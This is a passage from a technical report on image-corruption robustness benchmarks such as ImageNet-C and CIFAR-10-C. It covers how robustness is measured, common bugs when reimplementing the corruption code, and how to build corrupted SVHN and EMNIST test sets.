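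Much depends on how they define robustness. A model with better accuracy on the ordinary test set usually has better accuracy on new photographs too, and they don't want to count that as robustness. They therefore fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from ordinary accuracy, using only models without any special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

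$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

By this measure, most robustness methods gave no benefit on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small (for example, 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes), and one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the curve.

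Laugros and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2021. They calculated each model's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-C and on five natural test sets, then correlated the drops across 21 models. The table shows the correlations for ImageNet-C and for suites of 18 corruptions that they drew evenly from six groups of overlapping types.

| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Balanced suites (average) |
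|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified) | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a repeat of the original collection) | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.748 |

Balancing the groups helps on average. In suites of 12 corruptions, making the six groups increasingly unequal in size lowered the mean correlation from 0.740 to 0.680. But the advantage over ImageNet-C comes from drawings, artworks and photographs selected for being difficult. ImageNet-C is the better predictor on ImageNet-V2, the closest of the five test sets to ordinary new photographs.

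These correlations conflict with Taori and colleagues' result less than they seem to. Laugros and colleagues use the raw drop in accuracy and don't subtract what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. They state that ordinary accuracies are comparable in all their experiments, but their models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101. Larger, more accurate models may lose less on every test, which would produce a correlation without any special link between synthetic and natural robustness. The raw correlation may be all that matters to someone choosing between two finished models, but Taori and colleagues' discouraging result is more relevant to someone developing a robustness method.

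Mintun and colleagues suggest that findings on natural shifts conflict because a synthetic corruption predicts a natural failure only when the network represents the two similarly. Robustness to synthetic blur would then carry over to blurred photographs but not to sketches. They didn't test this on natural images, but it fits the evidence from synthetic corruptions. It suggests that someone making a corrupted SVHN should start by looking at what is wrong with real photographs of house numbers.

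### Training data that already contain the corruptions

When Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, most of the models that people tested on it had learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that such collections already contain blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer measures how a model handles the unfamiliar. They give three pieces of evidence:

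- Searching LAION, a large public collection of web images with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar pictures.
- Current models score high on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C and differ little from one another.
- In the features of a CLIP network, the statistical distance to LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark.

The first point shows that the corruptions occur in the training data, but not how often. The second is weaker because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a high score could also mean that the models generalize well. The third supports their claim that the new images are less like web images. None of the three shows that exposure to corrupted pictures caused the high scores. Showing that would require training a model on a web-scale collection with the corrupted pictures removed, which would be expensive.

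Their replacement consists of six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five intensity levels. One rebuilds the image from small tiles that are themselves pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third alternates light and dark squares across it. The others add stickers, geometric shapes or digital glitches. Li and colleagues' argument largely requires them to give up realism, because a corruption that is common in real images is probably on the web, where the models would have seen it. Mu and Gilmer's realism criterion therefore conflicts with novelty for any model trained on web images.

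They also relax label preservation. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, would do no better than guessing. People who are guessing can't be relied on to give an image its original label. To show that the images remain solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the picture mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. The images therefore retain information about the object, but Li and colleagues suspect that the network uses cues that people don't.

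For comparison, 19 people classified the distorted images in a laboratory, giving 11,400 answers in total. The best models did about as well as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and much better on the other three distortions. In earlier studies, people easily beat networks. The new result makes human performance less useful as the target for a benchmark, because it may no longer be possible to design a new test that models fail and people pass.

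### The case for keeping the old suite

The objection to ImageNet-C applies to models with web-scale training data. Many experiments still train a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and for those networks the corruptions are as unfamiliar as they were in 2019. *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a typical example, tests whether networks that keep only some of their connections during training handle corruption better than full ones. On CIFAR-100-C, a sparse ResNet-34 beat the full version on 18 of 19 corruption types. The full ResNet-50 scored 38.38% on ImageNet-C and 40.38% on ImageNet-C-bar, so both suites are still hard for this sort of network. The paper reports results on both, and the sparse networks' gains appear on noise in each, which is better evidence than a gain on one suite alone.

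The old suite may still be useful for testing web-trained models. CLIP learned from captioned web images, including some noisy ones, but in SwordBench's 2026 results its accuracy still falls visibly starting at level 3 of Gaussian noise.

Familiarity also matters only for some questions. It matters when a researcher claims that a model generalizes to unfamiliar images, which ImageNet-C may no longer provide. An engineer who wants to know whether a camera system will work in fog needs foggy images, whether or not the model saw fog in training, and a mosaic of tiny pictures is a poor substitute. With small networks for digits and letters, it is usually still possible to tell which corruptions are unfamiliar, because the training sets are known and fairly uniform, and anyone can list the augmentations used.

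## Errors that enter when the code is rewritten

Mistakes in rewritten corruption code rarely make it crash. A fog function with the wrong constants still produces foggy images, and a classifier still gets some of them right, so the score looks normal. Finding most of these mistakes requires a deliberate test. The simplest tests use artificial images, such as a plain grey square, because their correct output is easy to work out by hand.

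### Noise added on the wrong scale

Networks usually receive standardised images. The loading code divides pixel values by 255, subtracts each colour channel's mean $m$ over the training set, and divides by the channel's standard deviation $s$, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If a researcher adds noise with severity constant $c$ after that step, converting back to pixel units gives

$$m + s\left(\frac{x - m}{s} + c\,\varepsilon\right) = x + s\,c\,\varepsilon.$$

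The noise shrinks by a factor of four. Level 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.025 instead of 0.10. The correct level 1 has 0.04, so all five mistaken levels are weaker than the mildest correct one. The ResNet-26 discussed earlier misclassifies 8.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.7% at the correct level 1. Its error at the mistaken level 5 would fall between those figures, making the network look very robust. On ImageNet, where $s$ is about 0.225, the same mistake turns level 5 into roughly level 1 (this report's calculations).

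Checking only a few corruption types can miss the error of corrupting images after standardisation instead of before. Blur and contrast give the same result either way, because both replace a value with a weighted average of values from the same channel. Noise, fog and brightness add a fixed amount, whose effect depends on the scale of the values. The published functions also clip to the range 0 to 1, which would set every standardised value below the channel mean to 0 and visibly ruin the image. Deleting the clipping makes the images look normal but leaves the wrong amount of noise.

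Other scaling mistakes are more extreme. Noise of 0.10 added to values that run from 0 to 255 vanishes when the code rounds to whole numbers. If the code drops the fraction instead, as the original does, about half the values fall by one level, which makes no practical difference. The reverse mistake is to pass an image that already runs from 0 to 1 to a function that divides by 255 again. The brightest possible pixel is then 0.004, and the noise is 25 times larger than that, so the network's input is almost entirely noise.

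If the code doesn't clip ordinary pixel values before converting them to 8-bit integers, values outside the range 0 to 255 usually wrap around, so 280 becomes 24. Noise then puts black specks on white areas and white specks on black ones. These specks look a lot like impulse noise, so a quick check of the images may not reveal the error.

Adding Gaussian noise to an image with every value at 128 reveals scale errors. The standard deviation of the pixel values should be about 10.2, 15.3, 20.4, 23.0 and 25.5 at severity levels 1 to 5. If the noise is added after standardisation, the standard deviation is only 2.6 to 6.4 once the image is back in pixel units. A plain white image reveals wrapping, because no correctly corrupted pixel should be near black (this report's calculations).

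### Standard deviation mistaken for variance

The constants for Gaussian noise are standard deviations, which writers easily confuse with variances. Level 4 of ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.26, so its variance is $0.26^2 = 0.068$. If a paper describes that level as noise with "variance 0.26", a literal reader will use a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.26} = 0.51$, about a third stronger than level 5.

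The same mistake can occur in code. For Gaussian noise, NumPy's random generator takes a standard deviation, but scikit-image's `random_noise` function, which the original code uses for impulse noise, takes a variance. Passing 0.10 to `random_noise` therefore produces a standard deviation of 0.32, more than three times the intended value. The error also shows up on the grey image, which gives a reading of roughly 75 grey levels instead of the correct 25.5 (this report's calculations).

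### Severity 0 means level 5

Python counts list positions from 0, so the corruption functions look up each constant at position `severity - 1`. If severity is 0, the function looks up position −1, which in Python means the last item, and applies level 5 without any warning, whereas a severity of 6 stops it with an error.

Python programmers usually write a five-step loop with `range(5)`, which counts from 0 to 4. The usage example for *imagecorruptions*, a PyPI package that adapts the functions to images of any size, uses this loop and passes `severity+1` to the function. Anyone who copies the loop but forgets the `+1` generates levels 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. Neither YAMLE nor the glass-blur function in imgaug checks for a severity of 0.

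The faulty loop doesn't change the average over the five levels, because it still includes all five. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C contrast as 94.7%, 94.2%, 93.7%, 92.5% and 85.7% from mildest to strongest. The faulty loop would put 85.7% first and move the other four figures one place along, leaving the mean at 92.2%. A paper's reported mean would therefore still be correct, but a graph of accuracy against severity would be wrong. A different mistake, `range(1, 5)`, leaves out level 5 and raises the mean to 93.8% (this report's calculation).

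A one-line check that rejects any severity outside 1 to 5 prevents the first mistake. In existing files, the grey-level figures given above should rise from the first block of images to the last.

### Resizing on the wrong side of the corruption

Shrinking has to come before the corruption because averaging pixels reduces noise. If a researcher adds noise at 0.10 to a 64-pixel image and then halves it to 32 pixels, each new pixel is the mean of four, and the noise drops to 0.05, between CIFAR-10-C levels 1 and 2. A blur with a radius of 1.5 pixels shrinks to 0.75, while brightness and contrast corruptions barely change.

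The order of adding noise and resizing also matters when images are enlarged. Many pretrained networks expect 224-pixel images, so researchers enlarge CIFAR images sevenfold. The released CIFAR-10-C images were corrupted at 32 pixels, and enlarging them turns each noisy pixel into a soft blob about seven pixels wide. Adding the same noise after enlarging produces fine grain. Averaged over the area of one original pixel, that grain has a standard deviation of only 0.014, about a third of the level 1 noise (this report's calculations).

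Subtracting the clean input from the corrupted one and comparing the differences at neighbouring pixels shows whether the noise was added before or after enlarging. The differences are strongly correlated in enlarged CIFAR-10-C images, but uncorrelated if the noise was added after enlarging.

### The glass-blur line

The line in glass blur that should swap two pixels works on greyscale images, but on colour images it only copies one pixel over the other. The line amounts to `x[p], x[q] = x[q], x[p]`, where `p` and `q` are the positions of the two pixels. YAMLE keeps the original loop as a comment, and imgaug still runs the same line.

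Python evaluates the right-hand side before it assigns anything, so this line safely swaps two ordinary values. NumPy returns a copy of a grey pixel, but for a colour pixel it returns a view, which changes when the stored numbers do. The table traces the line on a pair of colour pixels and a pair of grey ones, with A at `p` and B at `q`.

| Step | Colour pixels A, B | Grey pixels A, B |
|---|---|---|
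| Start | red, blue | 200, 50 |
| Evaluate the right-hand side | references to B and A | the numbers 50 and 200 |
| Assign to A | blue, blue | 50, 50 |
| Assign to B | blue, blue | 50, 200 |

By the last step, the reference to A points to a pixel that is already blue. The red value is lost, so B receives the blue it already had.

Copying the values first corrects this, and rewriting the code for speed may correct it by accident. YAMLE replaces the slow loop with a single operation on all the pixels at once, and NumPy returns copies when it looks up a whole list of positions. But the faster code doesn't swap pixels properly either. It reads every value from the image as it was before the pass, and it may write several values to the same position, where only the last one remains.

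The three versions produce different images. The table describes one pass with the 32-pixel settings, where a pixel's random partner is either itself or its neighbor above, to the left, or diagonally above and to the left. The results are this report's own calculation and ignore the borders.

| Version | Pixels that take the original colour of the neighbour above, left or diagonal | Average shift of the picture in each direction |
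|---|---|---|
| Original line on a colour image | 75% | half a pixel down and right |
| Corrected swap | 58% | none |
| YAMLE's fast version | 32% | under a tenth of a pixel up and left |

The corrected swap keeps every pixel, so movements in opposite directions cancel and the average shift is zero. The original line replaces about 300 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image with duplicates of other pixels.

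imgaug also has a faster glass blur, but it gives the same result as the original. It only draws the random numbers in advance and arranges them to match the original's order, starting from the bottom-right corner, and it keeps the original loop, including the faulty line.

The faulty line is the right one for reproducing CIFAR-10-C, assuming Hendrycks and Dietterich used it to make the released files. A true shuffle may imitate frosted glass better, but it is a different test. The difference could also affect an overall average, since glass blur alone caused 36% of the ResNet-26's added errors at level 1.

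You can tell which version a library contains by running one pass, with the two Gaussian blurs switched off, on a small image whose pixels all have different colours. Counting the colours that remain distinguishes the original from a true swap, and tracing where each colour went identifies the fast version.

### Motion blur without ImageMagick

The original motion blur needs ImageMagick, which is a nuisance to install, so people who adapt the code tend to rewrite the blur without it. According to its PyPI page, imagecorruptions no longer has this dependency and uses its own Python motion blur. YAMLE also has its own motion blur, written independently, which differs substantially from the original.

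ImageMagick's blur trails off to one side of each pixel. By the formula given earlier, this shifts the picture by about half a pixel at CIFAR level 1 and 1.7 pixels at level 5. YAMLE's kernel spreads equally to both sides, so it doesn't shift the picture. At level 1, a pixel keeps 57% of its own value with ImageMagick and about 40% with YAMLE, before the kernel is rotated. YAMLE also doesn't rescale the weights after rotating them, so they may not add up to exactly 1, which can slightly change the overall brightness.

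The blur also runs in a different direction. The starting kernel in YAMLE's code is labelled horizontal but fills a column of the grid, so it is vertical. After a random turn of up to 45 degrees either way, the blur is closer to vertical than to horizontal, while the original's is closer to horizontal. Snow uses the same helper function with angles around −90 degrees, so YAMLE's flakes streak sideways instead of downwards as in the original (this report's reading and calculations).

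Applying a blur to an image of one white pixel on a black background is enough to check it, because the output shows the kernel, including its direction and whether it spreads to one side or both. The output values should also add up to the brightness of the original pixel, apart from rounding.

### Old libraries and new ones

Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* lists the exact library versions that the original repository requires, including scikit-image 0.13.1, OpenCV 3.4.2.16, Wand 0.4.4 (the link to ImageMagick) and NumPy 1.14.0. In early 2019, when these versions were still fairly new, Ford and colleagues had to leave motion blur, snow and frost out of their in-memory results because they couldn't install some of the dependencies. An average from regenerated images may therefore cover fewer than 15 corruption types.

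The code may stop with an error under newer libraries, and the obvious repair can be worse than the error. The glass-blur code passes `multichannel=True` to scikit-image's Gaussian filter to mark the last axis of the array as colours. According to the release notes copied in *pypi scikit-image 0.19.0*, `channel_axis` replaces this argument, and scikit-image's *Latest release notes* describe a later version that completes the change. The correct repair is to write `channel_axis=-1`, as YAMLE does.

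Deleting the old argument also removes the error. This used to be fairly safe because, according to the documentation copied by pydocs, the older filter tried to detect whether an array held colours. The newer filter treats the array as having no colour channels, so it blurs across red, green and blue as if they were neighbouring slices of a 3D volume.

With a Gaussian of width 1, a plain red area of (200, 0, 0) becomes about (140, 60, 12). Glass blur filters twice, and at ImageNet's level 5 the same red would become about (101, 77, 55), a dull brown. The 32-pixel constants blur much less and give about (184, 15, 0), a change that is easy to overlook (this report's calculations). A plain red test image makes the fault obvious at any size, since a correct blur leaves a plain image unchanged.

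Related code also differs in how it converts values to 8-bit integers. The imgaug library drops the fraction, as the original scripts do, while the MNIST-C notebook *visualize corruptions* on notebook.community rounds to the nearest whole number. This is enough to cause the one-level differences described earlier.

### Constants for the wrong image size

A package can apply the right formula with constants meant for much larger images. imgaug copies the outputs of imagecorruptions, and its glass-blur function uses ImageNet's constants for every image size. At level 1, these specify two passes with Gaussian blurs of width 0.7. CIFAR-10-C's strongest level has the same number of passes and the same maximum pixel displacement, but its blurs have a width of only 0.4, so the package's mildest glass blur is harsher than the strongest one in CIFAR-10-C. At level 5, the package can move pixels by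 up to four places, an eighth of the width of a CIFAR image.

If the package handles its other types the same way, Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-sized image would have a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.38 instead of 0.04 to 0.10. Testing this on the plain grey image takes a few seconds. At level 1, a standard deviation of 10 grey levels means the package is using the CIFAR constants, and 20 means it is using ImageNet's.

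YAMLE, by contrast, chooses its constants by image size but doesn't support every size. Its frost function raises an error for images above 64 pixels, fog fails on a 224-pixel image because 224 isn't a power of two, and most of the functions don't accept sizes between 33 and 63 pixels. These errors are inconvenient, but much better than a plausible image corrupted at the wrong strength.

### JPEG storage

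Even correct code can produce different images if the researcher skips the light JPEG compression applied to ImageNet-C's photographs after corruption. To measure the effect, Ford and colleagues tested two Inception v3 networks, one of them trained with Gaussian noise, on the released files and on corruptions they generated in memory with the original code. The noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of the level 5 Gaussian noise images generated in memory, but only 10% of the released ones.

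The accuracies in the table are percentages averaged over the five levels. The JPEG figures for fog and contrast are this report's averages of the published per-level results.

| Corruption type | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG | Noise-trained, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
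| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 33.1 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Training with noise gains 27 points on Gaussian noise when the corruption is applied in memory, but fewer than 4 on the released JPEGs. The conclusion about fog also changes. Noise training loses 6 points on fog in memory, which looks like a real drawback of the method, but almost none on the JPEGs.

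This is probably because the network learned to cope with one specific kind of noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. JPEG usually stores colour at reduced resolution and loses some of the finest detail, so the noise in a compressed image is no longer independent, though people can hardly see the difference.

Ford and colleagues attribute the whole gap to compression, but resizing may also have contributed, because Inception v3 normally takes 299-pixel images and the standard ImageNet-C files have 224 pixels. Compression alone may not explain why the ordinary network loses 9 points on defocus blur, since a blurred photograph has little fine detail for JPEG to damage.

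The effect on noise also appears in ResNets, a different kind of network that normally takes 224-pixel images. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested ResNets on the released files and on a version without the extra compression. The table shows how much two kinds of noise training reduced each network's error on Gaussian noise, relative to the same network with ordinary training (calculated for this report from their results).

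| Network and training | Reduction on released JPEGs | Reduction without extra compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 12% | 42% |
| ResNet-200, Gaussian noise | 8% | 39% |
| ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian | 22% | 44% |

In all four rows, noise training looks far more effective without the compression. The gap between the two training methods also shrinks. On the released files, Patch Gaussian helps the ResNet-50 about three times as much as plain Gaussian noise does, but without compression the two help it almost equally.

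This comparison is also imperfect. Lopes and colleagues took their uncompressed version from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, where an early release apparently had cropping and resizing in the wrong order. The comparison also covers only 12 corruption types, leaving out glass blur, motion blur and snow. Still, two groups found the same large effect with different networks, and compression is the most obvious shared cause.

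Anyone regenerating ImageNet-C therefore has to compress the images at the same quality before comparing results with published ones. CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, is stored in array files, which Ford and colleagues note add no noise. A custom variant modelled on it should be saved as arrays or in another lossless format, because JPEG would add a second corruption to all 15 types.

### Random numbers during evaluation

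Generating corruptions in memory also means drawing new random numbers for every evaluation, unless the researcher fixes the seed. How much this changes a score has an upper limit. Let $n$ be the number of images and $p$ the average error rate. If each image gets its own independent noise, the standard deviation of the measured error from redrawing the noise is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

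With 10,000 images and an error of 20%, that is 0.4 percentage points for one corruption type at one level. Two papers that use the same code and network but generate their own noise could therefore differ by about half a point on that combination. This difference is much smaller than the effect of JPEG compression, but it is as large as some improvements that papers report.

The limit assumes independent draws, but parallel loading can repeat them. In *Reassessing adversarial training with fixed data augmentation*, Suri discusses the PyTorch and NumPy fault mentioned earlier, in which several loading processes start from the same random state, and points out that nearly all data loaders use more than one process. With four processes, a test set of 10,000 images could contain only 2,500 different noise patterns (this report's calculation). The average error should barely change, but it becomes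 less reliable than the formula implies. Builders can check for this by loading a few hundred copies of the plain grey image through the real pipeline and looking for identical outputs.

### Comparing new code with the released files

Hendrycks and Dietterich's advice, reproduced with the README on Ecosyste.ms, is to evaluate on the released files. This avoids nearly all of these problems, because the files include the oddities of the original code and stay the same for everyone even if scikit-image changes. The only errors left are in how the files are read, such as resizing the images or mislabelling the severity levels.

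The advice can't help where no files exist. Someone who wants a corrupted SVHN has to run some version of the code. But CIFAR-10-C can still serve as an answer key, because its images have the same shape as SVHN's. The idea is to regenerate CIFAR-10-C with the new code and see whether it comes out the same:

1. Run the code on all 10,000 clean test images at every level and store the results in the released order. Check that the labels agree with `labels.npy`.
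2. For the six corruption types without randomness (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression), subtract the released images from the new ones. The result should be zero almost everywhere.
3. For the other nine, compare statistics at each level, such as the mean and standard deviation of the change from the clean image, the match between neighbouring pixels, and the average shift of the picture.
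4. Run one fixed network on both sets and compare its error for each of the 75 combinations of type and level.

In the second step, scattered differences of one grey level point to rounding or to a different version of an image library. Larger differences along the edges of objects suggest a wrong blur or scale factor, and a uniform difference across the image suggests a wrong brightness constant.

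The third step can also verify the severity constants. In the released Gaussian noise file, the standard deviation of the change at mid-grey pixels, divided by 255, gives the constant for each level, so there is no need to rely on YAMLE's list or any other copy. The measurement uses only mid-grey pixels because clipping reduces the spread near black and white.

In the fourth step, the comparison has to allow for chance differences in the random corruption types. At an error rate of 20%, the difference between two independent draws of the same corruption should have a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 points. With 45 combinations of random type and level to compare, some will differ by more than that by chance. A reasonable limit for any one combination is 1.7 points, or three standard deviations (this report's calculation). If the error rate is off by several points at every level of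 one type, the cause is almost certainly the code.

One network isn't sensitive enough to check every corruption type, though. On the released fog images, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested scores 94.9% at level 1 and 94.8% at level 2, so it wouldn't reveal a function that applied level 1 fog at level 2. Their network trained with mild Gaussian noise would, because its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 86.1% between the same two levels. The ordinary network is the better check for noise. It averages 59.3% on shot noise, compared with 91.8% for the noise-trained network, so an error in the noise can change its accuracy much more. Running both networks takes little time.

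Passing the comparison validates the code only for 32-pixel colour images, because the comparison never runs the branches for greyscale or other sizes. EMNIST needs a separate check, which can use the released MNIST-C files as the reference for the corruption types they contain.

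## Making corrupted versions of SVHN and EMNIST

Code that reproduces CIFAR-10-C exactly can still make a poor test set from other images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's severity constants for 32-pixel images come from CIFAR-10-C, which shows animals and vehicles. House numbers and handwritten letters differ from those images in contrast, in what appears near the edges, and in how easily corruption turns one class into another.

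### Faint digits in SVHN

SVHN has 32-pixel colour images like CIFAR-10's, so every corruption function runs on it. Its test set is larger, with 26,032 images according to *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020). A loader written for CIFAR-10-C reads five blocks of 10,000 images, so on an SVHN file with the same layout it would report results for levels 1 to 5 using only images from levels 1 and 2.

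Contrast is the larger problem. The constants commonly used to standardise SVHN include a standard deviation of about 0.20 per colour channel, compared with about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Part of that 0.20 comes from differences between photographs rather than between a digit and the wall behind it. Some digits are also blurry because crops smaller than 32 pixels had to be enlarged.

The table compares a clear digit, 120 grey levels away from its background, with a faint one, 24 levels away. It shows how much of each digit's difference from its background remains at level 5 with the 32-pixel constants in YAMLE. For fog, the brightest pixel is 255 in the clear photograph and 153 in the faint one (this report's calculations).

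| Corruption at level 5 | Clear digit | Faint digit |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 120 | 24 |
| Fog | 48 | 7 |
| Defocus blur, across a one-pixel gap | 40 | 8 |
| Contrast | 18 | 4 |

Fog degrades the dull photograph more because its formula scales the result by the image's own maximum. Gaussian noise doesn't change the average difference between digit and background, but at level 5 its standard deviation is 25.5 grey levels, slightly more than the faint digit's contrast. A reader can still pick out a long stroke because the noise averages out along it. The noise averages out much less over a gap of four or five pixels, which may be all that separates a 3 from an 8.

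The brightness corruption can erase a digit. At level 5 it turns every grey pixel above 178 white, so a digit painted at 200 on a wall at 230 disappears. Light digits can also lose more contrast than dark ones. On a wall at 150, a digit at 215 loses more than half of its contrast because its pixels reach the maximum value while the wall's pixels get the full increase, whereas a digit at 85 loses none (this report's calculations).

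A corrupted SVHN may not be harder than CIFAR-10-C overall, because digits have simpler shapes than frogs and a clear digit can probably stay legible under more noise. But the same constant may be too mild for clear digits and make faint ones unreadable, and an average over both hides this. Sorting the training images by contrast and checking the faintest tenth at level 5 can reveal the problem before the full dataset is generated.

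### Neighbouring digits

An SVHN label refers only to the digit in the middle of the crop, even when neighbouring digits are visible at the sides. Shifting an MNIST image only brings in more black background, but shifting an SVHN image can move the labelled digit away from the middle and a neighbour towards it. If their centres are 14 pixels apart, a 7-pixel shift can leave both equally far from the middle, which makes the label ambiguous (this report's calculation).

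Shifting the image also leaves an empty strip that needs filling. Repeating the edge pixels smears whatever was there, and mirroring them can produce a backwards digit. Taking a new crop from the original street photograph gives the most natural image, but it may bring in the whole neighbouring digit. Shrinking the digit within the frame creates the same problem on both sides.

The 15 main corruption types don't include translation, and the shifts they cause by accident are small. Elastic transformation moves its three fixed points by up to 2.6 pixels and fills the border by mirroring. Shifts of this size are probably safe, since *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* uses random two-pixel translations when training on SVHN. The paper flips images left to right only for CIFAR-10, presumably because a mirrored digit isn't a proper digit.

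Alterations that work in training don't necessarily preserve labels, though. *RandAugment* (2019), a method that alters training images at random, kept the same list of alterations for SVHN even though earlier work had found that a different mix works better for digits. One network trained this way reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.2% when it was trained with 531,000 extra photographs. That doesn't show that every altered digit remained readable, because a few spoiled images do little harm in training. In a test set, each spoiled image is likely to count as an error.

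### Fitting EMNIST into the code

EMNIST images are 28 pixels wide, which is too small for imgaug and for YAMLE's fog and elastic transformation, so researchers have to pad them to 32 pixels or enlarge them.

Padding adds two black pixels on each side, and cropping them off afterwards restores the original size. This doesn't change stroke width or noise strength. The main side effect is on the contrast corruption, because the extra black lowers the image's mean. If the mean falls from 0.17 to 0.13, level 5 contrast gives the background a value of about 28 out of 255 instead of 37 (this report's calculation).

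Enlarging the images to 32 pixels and shrinking them back afterwards does more damage than padding. The shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces Gaussian noise to about 62% of its intended strength if the code averages by area (this report's calculation). It also softens the strokes, so the corrupted images no longer match the clean ones in sharpness. Padding is better unless the network takes 32-pixel input, in which case the clean test set needs to be enlarged in the same way.

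EMNIST letters also fill more of the frame than MNIST digits, which usually sit in a 20-pixel box. Cohen and colleagues aimed to use as much of the frame as possible. They softened each 128-pixel black-and-white scan, cut out the character, centred it in a square with a two-pixel border, and shrank the result to 28 pixels.

A two-pixel border leaves little room for geometric corruptions. By this report's calculation, a letter that fills a 24-pixel square needs 30.8 pixels after a 20-degree rotation, but the image is only 28 pixels wide, so an M or an X can lose the ends of its strokes. A 20-pixel MNIST digit needs only 25.6 pixels and still fits. EMNIST's border may be even thinner than two pixels, because Cohen and colleagues describe adding it before shrinking the image to its final size. A translation that is harmless on MNIST could therefore cut off part of an EMNIST letter.

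The orientation of EMNIST letters also needs checking, because some common loading code returns them with rows and columns swapped. If the script corrupts the letters before turning them upright, snow falls sideways and motion blur runs in the wrong direction.

### From grey to colour and back

Several corruption functions need three colour channels, so YAMLE's wrapper converts a greyscale image to colour, runs the function, and converts the result back to grey. This works for fog, which adds the same map to all three channels, but it changes the noise corruptions, because converting back to grey averages the separate random values in the three channels.

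The standard conversion weights the channels by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. For independent noise with standard deviation $c$ in each channel, the grey image ends up with

$$c\,\sqrt{0.299^2 + 0.587^2 + 0.114^2} \approx 0.67\,c.$$

The table applies this to the five levels of Gaussian noise, ignoring clipping (this report's calculation).

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended standard deviation | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
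| After conversion back to grey | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.067 |

Level 5 therefore falls between the intended levels 2 and 3. imgaug avoids this by keeping only the first channel, so two researchers who both report "Gaussian noise, level 5" on EMNIST may have used noise of 0.067 and 0.10. Enlarging the letters and shrinking them back would further reduce the 0.067 to about 0.042, close to the intended level 1.

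Clipping also changes how the background looks. With single-channel noise, about half of the black pixels stay black. With three channels, a pixel stays fully black only if all three noise values are negative, which happens about one time in eight, so the background becomes a fairly even dark grey with fewer sharp specks.

Impulse noise becomes a different corruption. Applied directly to a greyscale image at level 5, it would turn 3.5% of black pixels white. YAMLE instead adds the noise in RGB and converts the image back to greyscale. This brightens about 10% of black pixels, but nearly always in only one channel, so they become grey dots with values of 29, 76 or 150 instead of 255 (this report's calculations). A network's robustness to these fainter dots may not carry over to white ones.

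The saturation corruption has almost no effect on greyscale images. With the constants in YAMLE, levels 1 to 3 leave a grey image unchanged, and levels 4 and 5 only darken white strokes to about 237 and 219 (this report's calculation). A greyscale benchmark that includes it therefore partly measures clean accuracy.

The three noise functions run on greyscale arrays without conversion, so the simplest remedy is to skip the wrapper for them. The fault is visible on the plain grey image recommended earlier, where the standard deviation at level 5 is about 17 grey levels instead of 25.5. Corruption names in YAMLE's wrapper also number the levels from 0, so `gaussian_noise_4` means level 5.

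### White strokes on black

Most of the published functions were written for photographs, where most pixels have intermediate values, but EMNIST letters are nearly pure white on pure black. The table shows how the level 5 contrast and brightness corruptions change such a letter, and the same letter in black on white. Each cell gives the grey level of the letter, then of the background. These are this report's calculations for a letter that covers 17% of the image.

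| Corruption | White on black | Black on white |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 255, 0 | 0, 255 |
| Contrast | 75, 37 | 180, 218 |
| Brightness | 255, 76 | 76, 255 |

Inverting the image doesn't affect how much contrast remains. Whether the letter or the background is white, the two are 38 levels apart after the contrast corruption and 179 apart after the brightness corruption. In a photograph with mid-range pixel values, the brightness corruption raises every value equally and preserves the differences between them. Here white can't get any brighter, so the corruption only lowers the contrast, by 30%.

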